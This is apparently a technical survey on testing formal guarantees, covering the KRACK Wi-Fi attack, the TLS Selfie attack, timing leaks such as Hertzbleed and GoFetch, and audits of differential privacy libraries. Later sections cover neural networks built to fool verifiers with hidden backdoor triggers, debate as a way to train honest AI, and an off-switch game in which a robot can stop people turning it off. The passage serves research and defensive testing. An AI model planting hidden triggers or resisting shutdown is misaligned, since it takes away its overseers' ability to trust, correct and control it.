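Wi-Fi's main encryption method uses the key and the packet number to generate a keystream, a string of bits that looks random. It combines this with the data by exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. If two packets P₁ and P₂ use the same key and number, they get the same keystream S:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S

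An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ S ⊕ P₂ ⊕ S = P₁ ⊕ P₂

because S ⊕ S is all zeros. The keystream has disappeared. For example, suppose that one packet contains the letter Y, the other contains N, and the keystream is 10110010:

| | First packet | Second packet | Combined by ⊕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 01011001 (Y) | 01001110 (N) | 00010111 |
| Encrypted | 11101011 | 11111100 | 00010111 |

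The bottom right entry equals the one above it, although the eavesdropper computed it from encrypted data alone. If he correctly guesses that the first packet is Y, he can compute 00010111 ⊕ 01011001 = 01001110, which is the code for N. Such guesses are often easy because network packets contain a lot of predictable text.

When Wi-Fi traffic is encrypted with CCMP, the attacker can decrypt and replay packets but not forge them. He can still take over an unencrypted web connection and insert content into it. With TKIP or GCMP, two other Wi-Fi encryption methods, he can also forge packets.

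### What the 2005 proof had established

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proved, as Vanhoef explains, that this handshake keeps the session key private and that each side confirms the other's identity. Both remain true during his attack. Another researcher had proved that CCMP protects data as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

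The two proofs together don't show that the data is safe, because that also requires a proof that no packet number repeats. Whether one repeats depends on when the client installs the key, which neither proof modelled. SP1's theorems about single instructions had a similar gap between them. Where two proved protocols share a key, a tester can take each precondition of one and ask which theorem about the other establishes it. In this case, no theorem established that packet numbers never repeat.

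The standard made this easier to miss. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* lists imprecise specifications among the concerns raised by the attack, popularly known as KRACK. The original Wi-Fi amendment gave pseudo-code for processing handshake messages but did not specify when to process them. A later amendment added a detailed diagram of the client's states, and it explicitly lets a client that has finished the handshake accept message 3 again.

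Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, give three reasons why the 2005 approach could not have found the attack:

- It did not model the properties of the encryption that protects the data.
- Of all the counters, it modelled only the one for the group key, and it stated that this counter always increases. On devices that follow the standard, it may not.
- It treated each protocol as a straight line of messages and so left out many of the steps by which a real device can return to an earlier state.

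Any one of these would have hidden the attack. He and colleagues say in their abstract that the proof holds for a variety of failure recovery strategies, so a reader could easily think it covered resent messages.

Vanhoef thinks his attacks do not contradict the proofs. That seems right for the session key, but it may be too generous to the proof for the group key if that proof relied on a counter that can go backwards on devices that follow the standard.

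### Giving the attacker a new rule

The first repairs were based on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one in 2017, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found variants of the attack that bypassed both.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model detailed enough to represent the attack. It includes the four-way handshake, the group-key handshake, resent messages, a power-saving sleep mode and data encryption. They used Tamarin, a tool that searches for a proof or an attack. Tamarin normally models encryption as perfect, so they added a rule that anyone who has two different messages encrypted with the same key and number learns the key. A real attacker usually gains less from a repeat, so a proof against the stronger attacker also covers a weaker one.

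Without repairs, the model contains the reinstallation attacks. This is an important check, because a model in which a known attack is impossible can't show that a repair prevents it. Cremers and colleagues then added two repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested:

- A client does not reset the counter of a key that is already installed.
- A client deletes the group key before it enters sleep mode.

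With both in place, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the four-way handshake authenticates both sides. The proof has about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin needed around two hours and some human guidance. Showing that no packet number repeats was the hardest part of proving the session key secret, and earlier attempts to verify the protocol had skipped it.

In the model, the attacker can also learn some clients' shared secrets, for example by watching a person type a password. The proof shows that this doesn't expose the session key of a client whose own secret is still safe. On a home network, however, everyone uses the same password and so has the same secret. A guest who knows it and records another person's handshake can compute that person's session key. As before, the proof doesn't cover a cheating insider, but this time the theorem states the condition that excludes one.

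Other assumptions in the model are worth testing on real devices. One is that a client never runs a four-way handshake and a group-key handshake at the same time. Cremers and colleagues believe this agrees with the standard, but a program might not enforce it. They also did not settle whether an attacker can still make a client reinstall a group key and accept old group messages. The model also excludes errors in individual products, such as Kr00k, a flaw in which some Wi-Fi chips kept sending data after the client had disconnected.

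Cremers and colleagues concluded that the reinstallation attacks seemed to be the only remaining way to attack the protocol's design, but noted that they had not modelled the wider Wi-Fi standard. In *Fragment and Forge* (2021), Vanhoef described three design flaws in how Wi-Fi splits large packets and joins small ones, a part of the standard that the model had left out.

### A device that talks to itself

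In Lowe's model, Alice had one role and the bank had another, but many real devices act in both roles. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, lets two devices authenticate each other with a key they already share instead of certificates. Drucker and Gueron (2019) reported an attack on this option in *Selfie: reflections on TLS 1.3 with PSK*.

Suppose two servers share such a key, and either may open a connection to the other. The first server sends an opening message to the second. An attacker intercepts it and returns it to the first server, which treats it as a request from its partner. The attacker keeps sending the first server's messages back to it. Every authentication check succeeds because both ends of the connection have the right key. The first server now has a secure connection to itself but treats it as a connection to its partner. If it sends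 a query to check whether its partner has saved a backup, it may answer "yes" itself, even if the partner has no backup.

The attacker learns no secrets but breaks mutual authentication, which security proofs for TLS 1.3 were supposed to guarantee. Drucker and Gueron traced the problem to the proofs' models, which did not account for one party using the same key as both client and server. They demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. The attack does not affect ordinary web browsing, because a browser connects as a client and checks the server's certificate.

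Designers can make the handshake safe by including both parties' names, much as Lowe did in 1995, or by giving each key a fixed client and a fixed server. A tester needs only a relay that returns messages to their sender.

### What an attacker can measure

All these attackers work with messages. Someone who can time a computer's operations, or run a program on it, may learn secrets that no message contains. seL4's proofs don't cover timing, but cryptographers often model part of it.

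Suppose a door lock has a four-digit code and allows unlimited guesses. If its program compares the digits one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail. A thief with a precise enough clock can therefore find each digit separately. He needs at most 10 guesses per digit, or 40 in all, instead of 10,000. The program can prevent this by comparing all four digits every time and deciding only at the end.

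The constant-time model makes this idea precise. Let L(p, s) be the list of branches a program takes and memory addresses it uses when it runs on public input p and secret s. The program is constant-time if, for every p and any two secrets s and s′,

L(p, s) = L(p, s′)

Stricter versions also record the inputs to instructions such as division, because those inputs can affect how long the instruction takes. A division caused the timing flaw in ML-KEM implementations that Cryspen's work helped uncover.

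The definition of a constant-time program doesn't mention time, despite the name. It relies on the assumption that a secret can affect what an attacker can measure only through branches, addresses and perhaps a few slow instructions.

### Two processors that leaked more

*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that the assumption fails on ordinary Intel and AMD processors. These processors adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and heat. Power consumption depends slightly on the data, so the clock speed can too. A constant-time program can therefore vary in duration even if it always takes the same number of clock cycles. For example, a calculation of 3 million cycles takes 1.000 milliseconds at 3.0 GHz and 1.034 milliseconds at 2.9 GHz.

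The researchers attacked two implementations of the encryption method SIKE that programmers had written to be constant-time. They sent a server specially chosen messages. If a certain bit of the secret key had one value, the rest of the calculation worked almost entirely on zeros, which needs less power, so the processor ran faster and the server answered sooner. They timed the answers over a network and recovered the full key from one implementation in 36 hours and from the other in 89. An unrelated mathematical attack broke SIKE that summer, but the effect on clock speed doesn't depend on SIKE.

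*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a different leak in Apple's M1 processor. To save time, the processor inspects data that it loads from memory. If a value looks like a memory address, the processor fetches the contents of that address into its cache, a small fast memory, before any program loads them. A constant-time program never uses a secret as an address, but this processor may do so on its own.

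The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim. He chooses inputs so that an intermediate value in the victim's calculation looks like a memory address only if his guess about part of the key is right. He then times his own memory accesses to see whether the processor fetched data from that address. The researchers extracted keys from implementations of four algorithms, including Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM.

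A proof that any of these programs was constant-time would still have been valid, because each program took the same branches and used the same addresses for every secret. On Apple's M3, a program can turn this prefetching off by setting a processor option, but the researchers found that the same option doesn't turn it off on the M1 or M2. Anyone who relies on a constant-time proof therefore has to record the processor and its settings along with the program.

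### Contracts between programs and processors

A leakage contract states what a processor may reveal, so that somebody can check the processor as well as the program. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021) set out the idea in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*. For a program P with input a, let K(P, a) be the list of observations that the contract allows an attacker, and let H(P, a) be what he can measure on the hardware. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and any two inputs a and b:

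if K(P, a) = K(P, b), then H(P, a) = H(P, b)

The programmer proves that changing the secret never changes K. The processor's designer shows that the condition above holds. Together, these two results imply that changing the secret never changes H, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret from his measurements.

The constant-time model is one such contract, and it lets the attacker observe branches and addresses. GoFetch is a counterexample to the processor's side of this contract, because two runs with the same branches and addresses leave different data in the cache. Other contracts let the attacker observe more. Processors often guess which branch a program will take and start executing it before they know, and some contracts include the addresses used during a wrong guess. A program that is safe under such a contract is safe on more processors but harder to write.

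Researchers can prove that a processor satisfies a contract if they have its design, as Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) did for three small open-source processors. The designs of commercial processors are secret, so testers search for counterexamples instead. Revizor, a tool by Oleksenko and colleagues (2022), generates random programs and finds pairs of inputs that, according to the contract, an attacker can't tell apart. It then runs each program on the real processor with both inputs. If the cache ends up in different states, the processor has broken the contract.

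*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to the boundaries between virtual machines, between programs, and between a program and the operating system. On six Intel and AMD processors, the tests found four new leaks and many known ones, and raised only two false alarms. AMD published fixes that year for leaks found in this work. These tests are more relevant to a cloud company whose customers share machines than earlier tests within a single program.

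The result still depends on what the tester includes in H. These tools mostly examine the cache, but a processor can leave the cache in the same state on both runs while its clock speed differs. Such a processor would pass the test and still be vulnerable to Hertzbleed. To look for that leak, a tester has to run the deployed program long enough to affect the processor's power management and compare the total running time for different secrets.

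## Testing privacy and robustness guarantees for machine learning

Hertzbleed and GoFetch recovered keys while programs were using them. A machine learning model can leak a secret long after training, because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on than on new ones. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on that leak. Robustness certificates address attackers who alter an image to change a model's answer. Both guarantees come with a number, and testers have found real systems where the number was wrong or didn't mean what users assumed.

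### What differential privacy limits

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and publishes it. An attacker who can tell from the model that Alice's record was in the training data has learned that she was a patient. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

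Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, such as Alice's. Under differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, any result is at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely with her record as without it. A nonzero δ, often 0.00001, lets the probability of a result exceed that limit by up to δ.

Programs usually meet this condition by adding random noise to their answers. The designer first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. A count of patients with asthma has a sensitivity of 1, because adding or removing one patient changes it by at most 1. The amount of noise is proportional to the sensitivity divided by ε, so stronger privacy, which means a smaller ε, requires more noise.

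DP-SGD is the standard method for training neural networks privately. At each training step, it takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, meaning the direction in which that example would change the model. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients, and adds noise in proportion to the limit.

Before attacking a privacy guarantee, a tester should check what its proof means by "neighbouring" datasets. Some proofs add or remove a record, while others replace one record with another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) explains that a guarantee for replacements is typically twice as strong, because a replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition. One person may also have several records. If ε = 0.5 protects a single hospital visit and Alice made ten, the guarantee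 for Alice is only ε = 5, so her records could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. This is a requirement gap, because the hospital wanted to protect patients and the specification protects only individual visits.

### Turning an attack into a number

A proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit attacks the program to establish a lower limit, and if that limit is above the claimed value, the claim is false. The auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it. For each model, an attack guesses whether the record was in the training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the attack answers "yes" for models trained with the record, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often it does so for models trained without it.

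Let S be the set of models for which the attack answers "yes". Then TPR is Pr[M(D) is in S] and FPR is Pr[M(D′) is in S], where D is the dataset with the record. The definition of differential privacy therefore requires that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives the audit bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

For example, suppose a developer claims ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, and an attack has a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.05. At that FPR, the claim allows a TPR of at most e^0.5 × 0.05 + 0.00001, or about 0.082. If these are the attack's true rates, the claim is false, because ε must be at least ln(0.29999 / 0.05), or about 1.79, at that δ.

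But the auditor has only observed these rates in a sample. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed counts, and auditors often use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid even for small samples. To be safe, the auditor puts the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR into the formula. In this table, each limit has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence:

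| Models of each kind | "Yes" with the record | "Yes" without it | TPR at least | FPR at most | ε at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 0.272 | 0.065 | 1.4 |

The observed rates are the same in both rows, but only the larger audit refutes the claim.

The sample size also limits what an audit can detect. If an attack made no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, and the lower bound on ε would be about 5.6. An audit of that size could not refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the program added no noise. A tester should calculate this maximum bound before spending money on training.

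### A claimed 0.21 and a measured 2.79

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, which beat the best earlier results by a factor of 30.

The auditors took a digit image, gave it the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus this image. The attack classified a model as trained on the image if the model's error on it was below a threshold. The auditors had used preliminary models to choose the threshold and to pick the image from 25 candidates, and then discarded those models. Reusing them in the final test could have led the auditors to mistake a lucky combination of image and threshold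 for evidence.

The attack output "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. Allowing for sampling error, the auditors put the true positive rate at 4.491% or more and the false positive rate at 0.274% or less, which gives ε > 2.79. The chance that sampling error made this bound wrong was less than one in 10 billion.

The cause was a programming error. The program limited each example's contribution to a layer's gradient to 0.01. Because the training error was an average over a batch of 4,096 examples, the programmers set the sensitivity to 0.01 / 4,096. But the program applied the limit after the averaging, so one example could contribute the full 0.01, and the noise was 4,096 times too small.

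Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a much smaller audit, using 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor, could have refuted the claim with 99% confidence. They also suggest a check that needs no attack: the gradient of a batch of B examples can never be longer than B times the sensitivity. The faulty program fails this check. Its developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

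### Noise with gaps in it

A program can also calculate the sensitivity correctly, add the right amount of noise and still reveal the data. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) introduces the problem with a simple example. Suppose the true count is 6 or 7 and the noise is always an even number. An even answer then means the count is 6 and an odd answer means it is 7, no matter how large the noise is.

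Real programs had a subtler version of this fault. The Laplace mechanism, a standard way of making an answer private, adds noise drawn from a continuous distribution over all the real numbers. Computers approximate these with a finite set of floating-point numbers. The usual procedure generates noise by picking a random number between 0 and 1, taking its logarithm and multiplying by a constant, which can never produce some floating-point numbers. When the program adds the noise to the true answer, the values it can't produce differ from one true answer to another. In one of Mironov's examples, the true count is 0 or 1. A published answer of 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² is possible only if the count is 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only if it is 0.

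All four general-purpose systems for private queries that Mironov examined had this flaw. Even at ε = 0.000001, which should reveal almost nothing, a single answer could rule out a neighbouring database nearly 40% of the time. He attacked one system, PINQ, by asking how many records began with each possible character. He repeated the question until only one count remained possible for each, then moved on to the next character position. He reconstructed a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below 0.000001 by PINQ's own accounting.

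Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't fix this. If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³², an attacker can choose a query whose two possible answers differ by 2⁻³³, so the two sets of published answers don't overlap. Mironov solves this by rounding after the noise is added, to a step at least as large as the noise's scale, so that both databases can produce the same answers. His proof assumes that the computer rounds logarithms exactly.

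Rounding can also make the sensitivity wrong. Suppose a program starts with 2³⁰ and subtracts 2⁻²³ from it 2³⁰ times, which gives 2³⁰ − 128. If one person's data raises the starting number by 1, each subtraction is too small to change the total, which stays at 2³⁰ + 1. That person has changed the result by 129, although the mathematical sensitivity is 1.

Some developers replaced floating-point noise with whole-number noise to close one gap between the model and the implementation, but this opened another. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) reports that the time needed to generate whole-number noise can depend on its size, so an attacker who measures that time can estimate the noise and subtract it.

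An audit that compares a model's error with a threshold, as Tramèr and colleagues did, would probably miss Mironov's attack, because the evidence is in the last few bits of the answer. So a tester should also inspect how the program generates its noise.

### Proofs that sample and programs that shuffle

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that the program chooses its batches by Poisson sampling, which means deciding separately for each record and each batch whether to include the record. Most programs instead shuffle the records and split them into batches of equal size, because this is faster. The developers of DP-SGD wrote in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Others then trained with shuffling but reported privacy figures calculated for Poisson sampling.

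The difference matters because shuffling puts every record into exactly one batch on each pass through the data. An attacker who sees that Alice's record is missing from one batch can infer that it is more likely to be in one of the others. With Poisson sampling, the program decides independently for each batch whether to include each record, so one batch gives no information about the rest.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson sampling with shuffling for 10,000 batches and δ = 0.000001. When the noise is half the gradient limit, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.994 with shuffling. The corresponding limit on the ratio, e^ε, rises from about 7 to nearly 60,000. With neither method, ε would be about 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no protection.

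Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, then audited 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private training. They found a substantial gap in about two thirds of them. These are among the largest gaps for each dataset:

| Training data | Claimed ε | Measured ε at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365, images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
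| QNLI, text | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI, text | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The audits tested a simplified version of DP-SGD rather than the published models, and the attacker could choose every gradient. One of the two papers stated that its models were trained with shuffling, and the auditors inferred the same for the other from its code's default settings. So the figures are good evidence against the claimed guarantees, which are supposed to hold against any attacker, but they don't show that anyone could extract this much information from the published models.

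Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training with three attackers. For a small network trained on pictures of clothing, with 100 examples per batch and a claimed ε of 1.0, they found:

- An attacker who controlled only the target's gradient obtained a bound below 1.0, so this audit found no violation.
- An attacker who also inserted one gradient into each batch without the target obtained about 3.5. These gradients point the opposite way, which makes the target's batch stand out.
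- An attacker who controlled every gradient obtained 4.06.

The first attacker was strong enough to measure ε accurately in programs that used Poisson sampling. A tester who reused that attack on a program that used shuffling would have passed the program.

Some bugs are visible only to the strongest attacker. A search of public code found that about 2.6% of the relevant files divided the data into batches and then shuffled the batches, so each record always shared a batch with the same other records. The code was for ordinary rather than private training, but anyone could add DP-SGD to it. When the claimed ε was 0.1, the measured ε was 1.00 with this mistake and 0.09 without it.

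Developers can close this gap by changing the program or the proof. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical way to use Poisson sampling on large datasets by running the work in parallel. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives a tight analysis for another scheme, random allocation. Either fix works only if the program uses the sampling scheme that the proof assumes, so a tester should read the data-loading code before training any models.

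### How good audits are now

In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues set three aims for an audit: it should need few training runs, work without modifying the program, and be tight, meaning that its lower bound is close to the true ε. They found audits that were both efficient and tight for simple programs, but considered this far out of reach for DP-SGD, even with strong attackers.

The gap has since narrowed. An auditor can save training runs by testing many records in a single run, including each one at random and having the attack guess which were included. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes an improved audit of this kind. Its lower bounds reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit. The audit requires access to the training process, and it detected deliberate errors that earlier one-run audits missed, such as scaling the noise for half the gradient limit actually in use.

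These percentages show how large an error must be for the audit to find it. If the claimed ε is 4 and the audit recovers 63% of the true value, the true value must exceed about 6.3 before the bound rises above 4. At 84%, it must exceed about 4.8. A program whose true ε is 4.5 would pass in both cases.

According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), audits can come within about 30% of the proved limit under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. Under those assumptions, the true ε is not far below the claimed one, so there is little safety margin to absorb a bug. Early results of this kind gave the attacker full control over one example's gradients.

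The 2025 survey is also wrong to claim that if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the program satisfies it. In the same group's shuffling study, the weakest attacker produced a 95%-confidence lower bound on ε that was below the claimed 1.0, but the true ε was at least 3.5. The 95% applies only to the lower bound and doesn't limit how much higher ε might be.

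### Looking inside the program

A statistical audit can show that a program leaks too much but not where the fault is. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, built a tool that inspects the program as it runs. It first runs the program on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random choices, but substitutes the recorded results. The rest of the program should depend only on the noisy results, so it should behave identically in both runs. If it takes a different branch, private data has leaked into it. The tool also measures how far the inputs to each noise function differ between the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

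They tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. The faults include:

- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then calculated the answer from the original. One outlier could change it by any amount.
- In Private-PGM, a score was the difference between two numbers that could each change by 2. They could move in opposite directions, so the sensitivity was 4, but the program used a smaller value.
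- MOSTLY AI's engine ran two private calculations on the same column, each costing ε, and reported a total of ε instead of 2ε.
- Synthcity's noise formula gave zero noise for one permitted setting.
- Diffprivlib worked out the list of possible labels from the private data. If only one patient had a rare disease, the list revealed whether that patient was there.

They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. One bug they list, in SmartNoise SQL, made the privacy accounting too conservative, which harmed accuracy but not privacy. They found no violations in several libraries, including Google's and OpenDP.

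Many of the libraries also mishandled NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". Suppose a program limits incomes to 100,000 with the rule "if the income is above 100,000, use 100,000". Any comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN passes through and turns the whole sum into NaN. The sum is still NaN after noise is added, so anyone who sees it knows that the record is there. Of the libraries tested, only Google's consistently handled such values correctly. Checking how a library handles NaN takes a few minutes and should come before any statistical audit.

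### What a robustness certificate covers

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often invisibly, to make a model give the wrong answer. A robustness certificate for a classifier g at an image x is a proof that no small alteration changes the answer:

g(x + d) = g(x) for every change d of length at most r

The length of a change is usually its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. In the attacker model, the attacker can make any change of length up to the radius r, but none larger.

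Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such certificates. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. Its answer is the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if this class has a probability p above 0.5, the answer is certified within a radius of

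r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the image by a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r / σ, and the class keeps its majority as long as that value stays above 0.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. As in a privacy audit, p has to be estimated from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 0.56.

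A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole image by one grey level out of 255 changes each number by 1/255, so the change has length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. Nobody would see this change, but it is outside the certified radius of 0.64. The certificate does cover changing a single number by 163 grey levels, which could leave a visible dot. To cover the brighter image with the same σ, p would have to be about 0.9988.

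The classifier may well label the brighter image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A tester should list the changes that can happen in deployment, such as different lighting, a shifted camera or a sticker, calculate the length of each, and separately test any that are longer than r.

### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

In deployment, nobody knows an image's correct class in advance, so a developer might treat a large certified radius as a sign that the image is genuine. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed in 2020 that this is unsafe. Their attack makes changes that are far larger than the certified radius but hard to notice. It favours changes that vary smoothly across the image and are similar in all three colour channels, so they resemble a slight difference in lighting.

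The attack moves the image well inside the region where the classifier gives a wrong class. Noisy copies of the image then mostly agree on that class, and the program issues a certificate for it, often with a radius comparable to that of a natural image. The attack also worked against a second type of certificate, which limits the change to each pixel value separately.

These spoofed certificates are mathematically valid, because every image within the radius receives the same wrong answer. The requirement gap is that a certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same answer, not that the answer is right. If any part of a system accepts an image because its radius is large, a tester should attack that part with changes outside the radius.

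### When the verifier and the machine round differently

Neural network verifiers analyse a network's weights and try to prove that no permitted change to the input alters the answer. Many assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic.

In single precision, a common floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Suppose a network calculates x + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 with x = 1. A machine that adds first rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216 and gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. A malicious designer can use this difference to turn on hidden behaviour only when the machine does the operations in a certain order.

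Jia and Rinard showed how an attacker can exploit rounding errors in an untampered network. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove it robust. Then they searched the permitted changes for one where rounding errors changed the network's answer, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), built networks designed to mislead the verifier. They could also add a backdoor to an existing network, so that a trigger in the image changed the network's answer while the verifier still reported it as robust. Slightly changing the network's weights defeated this attack.

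A verifier can account for its own rounding errors with interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounds outwards, so that the exact answer lies between them. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) argues that this is the wrong target, because users need limits on what the deployed machine calculates. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts first obtains limits of 1 and 1, which are correct for exact arithmetic, but a machine that adds first returns 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the deployed machine's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

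Verifying the actual floating-point program would close this gap, but it is much harder. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the best network verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, but they use idealised models that omit the number format and numerical optimisations. General software verification tools can reason about floating-point code but don't scale well to large networks.

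The risk depends on who supplies the network. A company that trains and verifies its own network mainly has to consider inputs very close to the limit, as in Jia and Rinard's attack. A buyer or regulator who receives someone else's network also has to consider that it may contain a hidden switch, so a verifier's approval is much weaker evidence for them.

For a network from a trusted source, a tester can require a safety margin. If rounding can change each class's score by at most 0.0001, it can reduce the gap between the top two scores by at most 0.0002. The tester should accept only proofs that the gap stays above 0.0002 for every permitted change to the input. The 0.0001 bound also needs a proof that covers the deployed hardware and number format. Measuring the rounding error on a few thousand ordinary images isn't enough, because an attacker will look for an image where the error is larger.

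## Testing formal arguments about how AI systems will behave

The proofs discussed so far cover programs, protocols and models that somebody could run. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also prove theorems about AI systems that don't exist yet. Such a theorem usually describes a game, assumes that the players make their best available moves, and concludes that an AI system will be honest or let people switch it off.

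Testers can examine the assumptions of a formal argument even when the AI system it describes doesn't exist yet and can't be fuzzed. One way is to have people play the game that the argument describes, as Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues did with debate, a proposed method for training AI systems to give honest answers. Another is to read the premises as an adversary would, change one of them, and work out whether the conclusion still follows. Ryan Carey did this with the off-switch game, a model of a robot that can stop people from turning it off.

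### What the debate theorem establishes

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of. This works badly when people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and one can win only if the other loses. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single point that the judge can check. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

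Counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. Suppose one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. He has to say how many are in each half of the range. His two numbers must add up to nine, so at least one of them is wrong. His opponent picks a wrong half, and they repeat the process:

| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 |
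| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Each round roughly halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds.

The theorem covers many more problems. Let H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) be 1 if the judge decides on "yes" for question q after hearing statements x₁ to xₙ. With the best play on both sides, the debater for "yes" wins if

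there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1

Irving and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no problem in a class called PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which this statement is true exactly when the correct answer is "yes". PSPACE contains every such problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if solving it takes an extremely long time.

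The environment model behind this result makes two strong assumptions:

- Both debaters always find the best possible move, however much computation that takes.
- The judge is a fixed algorithm that always decides the final point correctly.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also list reasons for doubt, such as judges who keep the beliefs they had before the debate. In their one experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. But a computer can find nearly perfect moves in such a small game, so the experiment couldn't test debate between players who can't find them.

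### A team that tried to make debate fail

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from the second half of 2019 in which a team at OpenAI replaced the AI debaters with people who understood physics. One debater argued honestly for the right answer to a tricky problem, and the other defended a wrong one. A typical problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges who found the problems confusing to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

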